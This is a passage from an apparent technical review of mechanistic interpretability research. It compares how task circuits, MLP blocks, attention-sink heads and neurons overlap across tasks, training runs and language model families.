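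Recall measures the share of one circuit's neurons that are also in another. For Gemma 2 2B, the published circuit sizes and the minimum index of 0.35 imply that over 90% of the ARC Challenge neurons are also in the ARC Easy circuit, and that the circuits of the other four tasks contain about a fifth of the ARC Challenge neurons on average, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So the neuron-level circuits for different tasks are mostly separate, but the smaller ones share more with the others than the near-zero scores suggest.

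### A shared algorithm, or parts that every task needs

Merullo et al., Lan et al. and Mondorf et al. all take shared units as evidence that tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that the same overlap would appear if every task needed those units for some general purpose, such as putting tokens into a usable form.

If two tasks share an algorithm, their circuits should overlap more with each other than with the circuits of unrelated tasks, and removing the shared units should do little harm to performance on the unrelated tasks. If the shared units instead serve every task, the circuits of unrelated tasks should overlap too, and removing those units should harm performance on all tasks.

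For most components, the evidence supports the second explanation. Circuits for unrelated tasks overlap heavily, and ablating one task's circuit harms a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components they share and the components found in only one, this time counting only components that appear on every prompt. Removing the shared components caused the largest loss on every task except Addition.

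The components found in only one circuit usually weren't specific to that circuit's task either, since removing them hurt other tasks at least as much. Addition was again the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when the components unique to its circuit were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. Overlap alone therefore doesn't establish whether components are specific to a task or whether two tasks share a method.

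This does not refute the claim about IOI and Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues identified what the shared heads do, compared the circuits with those for dissimilar tasks, and predicted how the mover heads would respond to an intervention. Their argument therefore depends much less on the overlap score than one based on comparing two automatically extracted lists would.

Both explanations can be true of the same unit. Mover heads copy names in IOI, colours in Colored Objects and capital cities in World Capitals. Copying a selected word is a step in an algorithm, but many tasks need that step. A part explains less about any one task when more tasks use it. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn reusable parts because these parts help with new tasks.

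A claim that two tasks share an algorithm needs at least one unrelated task for comparison. Suppose the circuits for addition and subtraction have a Jaccard index of 0.6, and the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is similar to them in size and composition. If the addition and IOI circuits also score 0.6, the overlap between addition and subtraction is not evidence that they share an algorithm. If the addition and IOI circuits score only 0.2, a shared algorithm becomes more plausible. The next step is then to ablate the units common to addition and subtraction and check whether the model can still do IOI.

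## What the shared components are: MLP blocks and attention-sink heads

The components that unrelated tasks share are mostly MLP blocks. Li and Subramani listed the components common to all six tasks in one model, and only three were attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, whatever the task.

### Removing the shared and unshared parts

Splitting two circuits this way gives a *shared core* and two *exclusive sets*. In the invented pair above, the core is units 1 to 3, and only unit 4 is exclusive to capitals. If unit 4's function is specific to capitals, removing it should harm answers about capitals without affecting answers about currencies.

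At P = 100%, Li and Subramani found something close to this pattern only on Addition. On Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors MCQA, removing a task's exclusive set did little more harm to that task than removing a matched random set. They suggest that these components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

MLP blocks make up most of the core, which two tasks share, while attention heads are mainly in the exclusive sets. In Gemma 2 2B at P = 50%, the core is also much larger, with about 20 components compared with two to four in each exclusive set. Li and Subramani compared the exclusive sets with matched random sets but did not do this for the core, so some of the core's larger effect may come from removing more MLP blocks.

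MLP blocks may also explain why Addition is the exception. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG selects all 28 MLP blocks for the average Addition prompt and 17.1 for the average ARC Challenge prompt. At P = 100%, a task circuit can't contain more blocks than EAP-IG selects for the average prompt, so the ARC Challenge circuit has at most 17. The components exclusive to Addition in this pair therefore probably include ten or more MLP blocks.

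Addition seems to depend on these blocks more than the other tasks do, but the other tasks may still use them. At P = 100%, a block counts as exclusive to Addition even if another task uses it on 999 of 1,000 prompts.

### The 17 components common to six tasks

Li and Subramani compared the six task circuits of Llama-3.2-3B, found with EAP-IG at K = 10% and P = 50%. Seventeen components appear in all six: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads.

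The core shared by all six task circuits contains 14 MLP blocks. If each circuit's blocks and heads were selected at random, only about three blocks and no heads would be in all six. The published circuit sizes imply that each circuit contains between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. The two circuits with the fewest blocks have 16 each, so the core's 14 is close to the maximum of 16.

Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task to learn what the three heads do, and recorded where each head attends from the last token of the prompt. The table gives averages over the six tasks. Attention not shown in the table goes to other parts of the prompt template. L4H10 means head 10 of layer 4.

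| Head | Beginning-of-text marker | Body of the prompt | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% | 2% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% | 2% |

L4H10 gives the beginning-of-text marker 7.9 times as much attention as the whole body of the prompt, so Li and Subramani classify it as an attention sink.

L15H18, by contrast, gives the body of the prompt more attention than 99.9% of the model's heads do, and much of that attention goes to the words or numbers the task depends on. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in Addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean Logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. L9H21 divides its attention between the marker and the body. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

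Li and Subramani call this preliminary evidence that the core consists of general-purpose machinery. They analysed only the three heads, not the 14 MLP blocks. The list of core components also depends on the scoring method. In the two Llama models, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have a Jaccard index of only 0.15 to 0.45, so RelP might well give a different core.

### How much of a circuit consists of MLP blocks

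MLP blocks are overrepresented in the circuits of all five models, but how strongly depends on K and the scoring method. The table shows the mean share of MLP blocks in the task circuits at P = 50%, calculated from Li and Subramani's figures for the six tasks.

| Model | Share of all components | EAP-IG, K = 5% | EAP-IG, K = 10% | EAP-IG, K = 30% | RelP, K = 5% | RelP, K = 10% | RelP, K = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
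| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 100% | 94% | 37% | 47% | 43% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 11% | 100% | 98% | 39% | 44% | 42% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 64% | 34% | 12% | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 4% | 64% | 37% | 13% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 58% | 33% | 10% | 36% | 30% | 14% |

With EAP-IG, the share of MLP blocks falls as K rises because few are left to add. At K = 30%, the component-level circuit for a prompt in Gemma 2 2B already contains 24 to 26 of the 26 MLP blocks on average, depending on the task, and the rest of the circuit is attention heads.

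This also causes a problem when Li and Subramani compare the accuracy lost by ablating a task circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating a random control set. The control should contain as many MLP blocks as the task circuit but none of the same ones. The Addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 blocks, so none are left for the control. In the Gemma models, only a few are left. In these cases, a much larger loss from ablating the task circuit may show only that models depend more on their MLP blocks than on their heads.

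RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, and its selections differ more between tasks. At K = 5%, the Gemma circuits for IOI contain no MLP blocks, while those for Addition are mostly MLP blocks. The lack of MLP blocks in the IOI circuits is plausible, since Wang and colleagues explained IOI in GPT-2 small using only attention heads.

### The MLP backbone in formal and functional tasks

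MLP blocks are also the main components that circuits share in a study of other tasks and larger models. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) asked whether language models have separate mechanisms for language itself and for reasoning and knowledge. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain is divided this way.

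Of the ten tasks, five are *formal* and test the form of language, and five are *functional* and use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks include subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks include IOI, Greater-Than and naming the capital of a country. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 7B, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

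For each task and model, the researchers scored every edge with EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the fewest top-scoring edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The average circuit contained between 0.71% of the model's edges, for subject-verb agreement, and 3.00%, for Colored Objects.

The circuits shared few edges. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 both between functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. This gives little support for a single language network. Yet every circuit contained every MLP block in the model, and nearly all the edges common to all circuits ran between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this common network an "MLP backbone".

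Excluding the backbone shrank the circuits to half their size or less, but the median Jaccard index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The same pairs of circuits overlapped most with and without the backbone, so it does not explain why some tasks have more similar circuits than others. The excluded backbone must have included more than the edges common to every circuit. Those edges all fit inside the subject-verb agreement circuit, which is less than a quarter the size of the Colored Objects circuit, so removing them could not halve the larger one.

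Circuits with the same MLP blocks were still not interchangeable. When the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task's prompts, median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Much of the difference between tasks must therefore lie in the attention heads or in how the circuit connects its blocks.

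Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap when they selected whole components, whereas Li and Subramani found high overlap. Circuit size accounts for part of the difference. If two circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share all 28 MLP blocks and no heads, and each has 70 components (10% of the model), their Jaccard index is 28/112, or 0.25. If each has 175 components (25%), the index is 28/322, or 0.09. Hanna and colleagues' component-level circuits contained about 25% of the model on average, so the shared blocks had less effect on the score than they would in smaller circuits.

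### Why MLP blocks score high on every task

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks may do general work that every later step depends on, such as storing knowledge, putting tokens into a usable form or adjusting information about position. Hanna and colleagues found the backbone at all depths rather than concentrated in the early layers, so the shared blocks must do more than prepare the input. They also tested Llama 3 on symbolic sums and on repeating the last of four random tokens. These circuits overlapped slightly with those for the formal tasks, with an average index of 0.09, so the shared parts can't all be specific to language.

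Li and Subramani also suggest that one block may do separate work for different tasks, because models pack many features into each block. If a block uses one group of neurons for sums and another for names, the circuits for both tasks will include the block, and removing it will harm both tasks, even if the two groups share no neurons. The low overlap between neuron-level circuits fits this explanation.

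Their ablations in Gemma 2 2B suggest that both explanations are partly right. Removing a task's own neuron-level circuit eliminated all of the model's accuracy on Addition, and 55–72% of its accuracy on CopyColors MCQA and the two ARC tasks. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%. The neurons in a circuit therefore matter most for their own task, but other tasks also depend on some of them, or at least lose accuracy when so many neurons are missing.

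The third possible reason is size. An attribution score multiplies the change in a unit's output by a gradient, so a unit whose output changes more gets a higher score if the gradient is the same. With a gradient of (0.5, −0.3), a head whose output changes by (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.07, and an MLP block whose output changes by (2, 1) scores 0.7. Patching the block would indeed have a larger effect, but its higher score may reflect how much it writes into the residual stream more than what it does for the task.

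MLP blocks are much larger than attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, each block has about 75 million weights, while a head has one to two million. A fairer comparison might treat all the heads in a layer as one unit, or split each block into smaller groups of neurons.

Large changes in output can't be the whole explanation, however. EAP-IG and RelP use the same difference between clean and corrupted activations, apart from its sign, but multiply it by different things. If the size of the change alone decided the ranking, both methods would select about the same number of MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 94% of EAP-IG circuits but 43% of RelP circuits at K = 10%. EAP-IG's gradient calculation must therefore favour MLP blocks in this model, or RelP's must count against them. Patching each component directly on a sample of prompts would show which ranking better matches the components'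 actual effects.

### What an attention sink is

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term *attention sink* in 2024 for a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a marker for the beginning of the text. *Sink heads* are the heads that attend mostly to it. The usual explanation starts from the way a head calculates its attention weights:

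wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here sᵢ is the head's score for token i, wᵢ is the resulting weight, and vᵢ is the information the head would copy from that token. The weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something, even when no token is useful to it. But it can give nearly all the weight to a token from which it copies almost nothing. If the first of 100 tokens has a score of 8 and the others have a score of 0, the first token gets 97% of the weight. If v₁ is close to zero, the head then adds very little to the residual stream.

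The first token suits this purpose because of its position. Every later token can attend to it, but it never receives information from any other token (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). If the first token is always the same marker, its activations are identical in every prompt.

Sinks can take up a large part of a model's attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer.

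Switching heads off may be useful in itself. Each time a head mixes information from several tokens, their representations become a little more alike, and over many layers they could become hard to tell apart. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use theory and experiments in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* to argue that sinks protect models from this *over-mixing*. On this view, a sink head can help the model on every task by mixing in little information from other tokens.

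Giving attention heads a dedicated sink does not always stop them from using the first token as one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an experiment with a learned sink that is not a token in the text. Some heads put most of their spare attention there, but others continued to rely on the first token. This doesn't refute the explanation that heads use the first token only as an outlet for unused attention, since a model may keep using an outlet that works.

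### When sinks form, and whether they do anything

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed sink heads through the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu classified each head by the kind of token it favoured most. A head counted as a sink head if it favoured the first token most and gave it at least 30 times as much attention as the baseline for other tokens. By the end of training, sink heads made up 58% of all heads in Pythia, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE.

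In OLMo, the share of sink heads jumped from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints, at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens, while in the other two models it rose gradually. Sink heads first appeared around the middle of the network and spread from there, but never to the first two layers.

Xu compared this with the formation of *induction heads*, which continue a repeated pattern by helping the model predict B after "A B … A". In OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads appeared 10 to 20 times earlier in training than the point when half of all heads were sinks. Learning to copy a pattern and learning to use a sink therefore seem to be separate developments, at least in these two models.

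Some induction heads later became sink heads, and Xu tested whether they still contributed to induction. In Pythia, removing three such heads early in training lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points. After they became sinks, removing them made no more difference than removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, one head that became a sink also stopped mattering. Another head changed from induction to detecting repeated tokens, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

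This is good evidence that a sink head can be idle for a particular task. But Xu's models were only about 4–5% accurate on the induction test by the end of training, which makes small effects hard to measure. Each model also had only one training run, and a head that is idle for induction may still contribute to other tasks.

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes need their sinks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found many sink heads redundant, but also found that removing the first token can badly damage a model that learned to rely on it. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis for the claim that the sink carries global information and influences the output.

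A head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to its function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports on a group of sink heads in OLMo 1B after 2 billion training tokens. The heads did not yet favour the first token, but removing them already lowered accuracy much more than removing matched controls.

### Whether L4H10 is really idle

EAP-IG scored L4H10 in the top 10% on at least half the prompts of all six tasks, which should not happen if the head always did nothing. A head's score depends on how much its output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. The first token is the same in both, so a head that gave it all its attention would have the same output on both and score zero, whatever the gradient.

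There are several possible explanations:

- **It may be active at other tokens.** Li and Subramani recorded its attention only from the last token, but its score adds up effects at every token. L4H10 could be idle at the end of the prompt and still do useful work earlier.
- **The rest of its attention may matter.** About a quarter of its attention goes to tokens other than the marker, and these can differ between the two prompts.
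- **Its attention to the marker may change.** Suppose a head gives the marker 90% of its attention on the corrupted prompt and 50% on the clean one. It looks like a sink head on average, but it partly switches on when it detects something in the clean prompt.
- **Its score may be inaccurate.** EAP-IG only estimates the effect of patching, and Li and Subramani did not report patching this head directly.

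The first three explanations would make L4H10 more than an idle head and, unlike the sink label, would explain why it is in the circuits.

Even if the label is right, chance could explain one sink head among three. More than half of all heads in Xu's models are sinks, so three heads chosen at random would usually include at least one. Li and Subramani did not report how common sink heads are in Llama-3.2-3B. If the proportion is similar, the core contains no more sink heads than expected by chance, and sinks would not explain why circuits overlap.

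A few small experiments could settle the question. Researchers could calculate L4H10's score separately at each token and record its attention from those tokens on clean and corrupted prompts. They could then split its output into the part copied from the first token and the part copied from all other tokens, and patch each part separately. Finally, they could replace the head's output with its average and measure accuracy on all six tasks. If L4H10 is idle, accuracy should hardly change. If accuracy falls on every task, the head has a general function that can't be seen in its attention from the last token.

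## Comparing circuits across models

The label L4H10, which identifies the apparent sink head in Llama-3.2-3B, doesn't identify the corresponding head in other models. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so training can place a given function at any position in the layer. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP block. The Jaccard index matches units by number, so between separately trained models it measures only chance overlap.

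Components and neurons can be matched by their index numbers when one model was trained from the other, as with Gemma 2 2B and its Instruct version, or the checkpoints of one training run. For other pairs, a researcher first has to decide what "the same circuit" means. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish *implementation universality*, where models have matching parts, from *algorithmic universality*, where they take the same steps with different parts.

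### Matching units without their numbers

One option is to match units by role. For IOI, a researcher might look for *name movers*, the heads that copy the answer to the output:

1. Write a test for the role, such as whether a head attends more to the name that occurs once than to the repeated name.
2. Run the test on every head in both models.
3. Ablate the heads that pass, and drop any whose removal does no harm.
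4. Compare which roles each model fills, and which heads feed which.

This works for models of any size, but it finds only the roles that someone has thought to test for.

Another option is to match units by activity. The researcher runs the same text through both models, records each unit's activity at every token, and pairs each unit with the one in the other model whose activity is most similar. Every unit gets a best match this way, even if the match is poor, so the similarity score needs a baseline.

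The most demanding option is to test whether an intervention's effect in one model predicts its effect in another. The researcher fits a map between the two models' activations on ordinary prompts, then uses it to make the prediction. An accurate prediction is evidence that both models use the information in similar ways, even if no single unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

### Attention heads in retrained copies

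The easiest comparison is between copies of one model that differ only in their random starting weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by training about 1,200 small transformers in 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers. Most configurations had 50 copies, but the largest model, GPT-2 small, had five per configuration.

They matched heads by where they attend:

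1. Run 100 prompts through two copies and record each head's attention weights, from every token to every earlier one.
2. Take a head i in the first copy and a head j in the same layer of the second. Compute the cosine similarity of their weights on each prompt, and average over prompts to get s(i, j).
3. Keep the highest s(i, j) over all the heads j in that layer.
4. Repeat for every other copy and average the results.

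With N copies, the score is

stability(i) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ sₙ(i, j)

If a head's best matches in three other copies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is 0.7.

Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again near the output. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most matches still came from the same depth.

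Part of the dip may come from the score itself. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the first and last layers resemble their neighbours, so almost any head there matches any other fairly well. Middle-layer heads differ more from one another, so a missing counterpart lowers their scores more. Two heads that attend mostly to the first token will also score close to 1, whatever else they do. Attention weights also don't show what a head copies from the tokens it attends to.

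Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Heads can't differ much on very short prompts, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first. Prompts in circuit studies are often longer than a few words, so the scores from longer prompts are more relevant.

Switching the optimiser to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks. The models predicted text about as well as before. Most current language models are trained with AdamW, so the figure of 0.70 may understate how stable their heads are. However, they are also much deeper, and greater depth lowered stability in these experiments.

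The residual stream was more similar between copies than the heads that write to it. However, the researchers measured the residual stream with *centred kernel alignment*, a similarity score that ignores any rotation of the activations. Using this less strict score could account for some of the difference.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four retrained copies of a model at a coarser level. It maps measurements of all their heads throughout training and finds much the same large-scale structure in each copy, with some unexplained differences.

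### Universal neurons

Far fewer neurons than attention heads seem to have a close match in another model. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random initializations. For each neuron in one model, they searched every layer of another for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will be high by luck. They therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and subtracted:

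excess correlation = best match among neurons − best match among mixtures

averaged over the four other copies. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess is 0.6. They called a neuron *universal* if its excess was above 0.5.

By this standard, 1.3% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The copies of each model differed only in their random start, so the share should be lower between models with different designs or data. The threshold is also arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small three-quarters of the way through training and found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They judged each pair of copies separately instead of averaging over four, which may explain why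 their share at 0.5 is higher than the earlier 4.2%.

Universal neurons tend to be easy to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that respond to single letters, to a comma in the previous token and to medical text. They also found neurons that control how strongly an attention head attends to the first token, which in effect switches the head on or off. These neurons could help produce attention sinks.

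Neuron-level circuits might still recur across models despite the small share of universal neurons, because circuits might contain these neurons more often than expected by chance. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the universal neurons changed GPT-2's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second finding is hard to believe as described, since the others make up about 94% of the model's neurons. The effect of zeroing the universal neurons was also concentrated in the first layer, where damage affects every later layer.

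A strict one-to-one search can also miss looser matches. If one copy of a model detects medical text with a single neuron and another uses three neurons together, there may be no good one-to-one match for any of the four.

### Training time and model size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) gave early support to the idea that an algorithm can persist even when the components that implement it change, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training.

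Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. L5H9 was the model's main *successor head*, a head that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour late in training, just as L11H0 was acquiring it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

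To check whether the algorithm survived these changes, the researchers took the three steps of IOI in turn, from detecting the repeated name to setting the output, and computed for each

score = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating everything that could feed the same step

Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly constant during training in all tested models with at least 160 million parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that set the output.

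With a score of 50%, half the effect still comes from other parts of the model, which could be doing something else. The models also differed in some ways. Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used to spot the repeated name. All Pythia models learn from the same text, so their agreement may come as much from the shared data as from the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might not give the same result.

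Units are numbered the same way in every checkpoint of a model, so the researchers could also compare circuits directly with the Jaccard index. Circuits in larger models kept more of their units from one checkpoint to the next, although a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training.

### English and Chinese

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) first gave IOI prompts in English and Chinese to a single multilingual model, BLOOM-560M. They measured how often each head was active and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English task about verb tense, and the correlation was 0.48. The control shows how much similarity to expect from heads that are active on many tasks.

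GPT-2 small for English and a version of CPM for Chinese were trained separately but have the same architecture and number of parameters. Path patching revealed nearly the same sequence of roles in both, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other name. The heads that do the copying, called name movers, are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 in GPT-2, and L8H9, L9H10 and L11H7 in CPM. A Jaccard index that matches these heads by layer and head number would be zero, even though they do the same job at similar depths.

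The circuits differed in that GPT-2 has negative name movers, while CPM has a *copy suppression* head that takes its input directly from the heads that detect repetition. CPM is also weaker at the task, with the correct name as its top prediction on 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues identified the heads' roles with tests that Wang and colleagues had designed for GPT-2, and these tests make a GPT-2-like circuit easier to find than a new one.

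The circuits differ where the languages differ. For example, English marks the past tense on the verb, but Chinese does not. Another multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B, used a past-tense head mainly in English, though it used a copying head in both languages.

### Comparing numbers in three model families

Agreement is weaker between model families. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and all six were at least 98% accurate. The corrupted prompt swaps the two numbers, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No".

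They patched each head's output at the last token and measured how much of the logit difference this restored. They also plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varies most, to find the layer where the "Yes" and "No" prompts separate.

| Model | Strongest head | Second strongest | Do answers separate before the strongest head's layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | L17H1: 0.32 | L17H11: 0.28 | No |
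| Qwen2.5-3B | L24H5: 0.37 | L24H7: 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | L22H5: 0.33 | L23H0: 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L18H15: 0.22 | L20H1: 0.13 | No |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | L15H4: 0.23 | L13H21: 0.09 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | L25H8: 0.08 | L38H14: 0.07 | Yes |

In the four Qwen models, the strongest head is 61–67% of the way through the network, and the answer becomes visible only after that head's layer. The answer is visible two layers before the strongest head in Llama and several layers before it in Gemma. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads write the answer in Qwen, while the other two families compute it earlier and across more components.

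The evidence is good for Gemma, where no head stands out. It is weaker for Llama, whose strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as the next, a bigger lead than in any of the Qwen models. The plots also would not show an answer stored in a direction with little variation, so the heads in Qwen might be amplifying a faint signal rather than creating it.

Circuits within the Qwen family also agree only partly. In the two smallest models, one earlier head feeds both of the strongest heads. Patching the strongest connection between heads restored 0.40 of the logit difference in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, so there is little sign of the same connections in the larger model.

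### Four tasks in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes a wider comparison, across Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE splits each MLP block into 64 "experts" and runs eight of them per token. For each task, Xu picked small groups of heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

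The table gives the results for IOI in percentage points. Brackets show the average change for the random sets.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None (accuracy)* | *90.4%* | *87.8%* | *58.6%* |
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

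The most important group of attention heads differs between models. Previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, but removing them from OLMoE raised accuracy. A group's effect may not show up in accuracy, though. Removing OLMoE's inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

The other tasks were Greater-Than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and *variable binding*, where the model reads who lives in which city and must recall one of the cities. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had both the same leading group of heads and the same effect size. This is a very strict standard for similarity. The variable binding results for OLMo and OLMoE, for example, look more similar than different, because previous-token heads had the largest effect in both models, with losses of 32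 and 38 points.

The random sets prevented at least one wrong conclusion. Removing five heads chosen for the sequence task lowered OLMo's accuracy by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 points on average. Most of the drop therefore came from disrupting the first layer.

On the variable-binding task, removing the five Pythia heads that seemed to look up the city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were sink heads, meaning that they attended mainly to the first token. The five heads selected in OLMo were also mainly sink heads, but removing them lowered accuracy by 27 points. Knowing that a head is a sink head therefore isn't enough to predict what it contributes, even on one task.

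Xu's result for Pythia 1B appears to contradict that of Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers important in both smaller and larger Pythia models. Differences in method explain some of the conflict. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal harmed the task, and measured their effect along chosen paths. Xu chose heads by attention alone and measured final accuracy, which backup heads can keep high after other heads are removed. When Xu removed Pythia 1B's name movers and inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model favored the wrong name. So Pythia 1B does use these heads, but its reliance on them is harder to detect than GPT-2's.

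The IOI figures may also be unreliable. In Xu's tests, GPT-2 small named the right person on only 13% of prompts and preferred the right name to the wrong one on 57%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 97.5% and 99.5% on their own IOI prompts. This gap suggests that something about Xu's prompts or scoring is unusual, which could affect the larger models' results as well.

### Subspaces instead of units

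If the parts differ so much, perhaps they are the wrong thing to compare. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that researchers should look for whatever stays the same across models that do a task equally well. Schiffman's candidate is an *algorithmic core*, a small set of directions in a layer's activations that the task needs and that are enough for it. The method has four steps:

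1. Run many prompts and collect the activations at one layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the task's score with respect to each activation vector.
3. Find the directions along which the activations vary and the score responds. A direction that varies without affecting the answer drops out.
4. Keep only these directions and check that the task survives, then remove them and check that it fails.

Comparing models by their units can be misleading, as a small experiment shows. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers to predict a random sequence with four states. Each had a three-dimensional core inside its 64-dimensional activations. The cores were almost at right angles to each other, so their positions barely overlapped. But the best-matching combinations of coordinates had a correlation of about 0.99 between models, because the models held the same information along different directions.

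The same method gave a single direction for subject-verb agreement in each of six larger models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Reversing the activations along this direction made the models prefer the wrong verb form. The prompts' positions along each model's direction correlated at 0.92–0.97 between the GPT-2 models and at 0.62–0.94 between models from different families.

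High correlations are partly to be expected here, because any model that chooses verbs correctly must separate singular from plural somewhere, and a direction that drives the choice will reflect that. This explanation is incomplete, since Schiffman found that the correlations stayed positive after accounting for whether the subject and the distracting noun were singular or plural.

IOI provides a harder test because it takes several steps. In each of the six models, Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the last token. Together they have 16 to 143 dimensions. A matrix A, fitted on ordinary prompts, predicts the second core's state from the first:

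change at last token ≈ A × change at repeated name

Schiffman then replaced the state at the repeated name with the state from a prompt where the other name repeats. A model's own matrix explained 77% of the resulting change at the last token on average. A matrix carried over from another model explained 60%, and one carried over with a scrambled alignment explained none.

This is good evidence that the models store related information at the same two points and link it in similar ways. It doesn't show how each model gets from one point to the other, since two models could use different heads, or even different intermediate steps, and still have nearly the same matrix. So cores recur more reliably than circuits partly because they describe less of the computation.

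### Parts, algorithms and the trade-off

The claim that the same *parts* recur across models has the least support. It holds best for attention heads in the early and late layers when the same small model is retrained. Even between models that differ only in their random seed, only about 1–6% of neurons have a close match at the usual threshold. In different model families, the heads that matter most for a task can have quite different roles.

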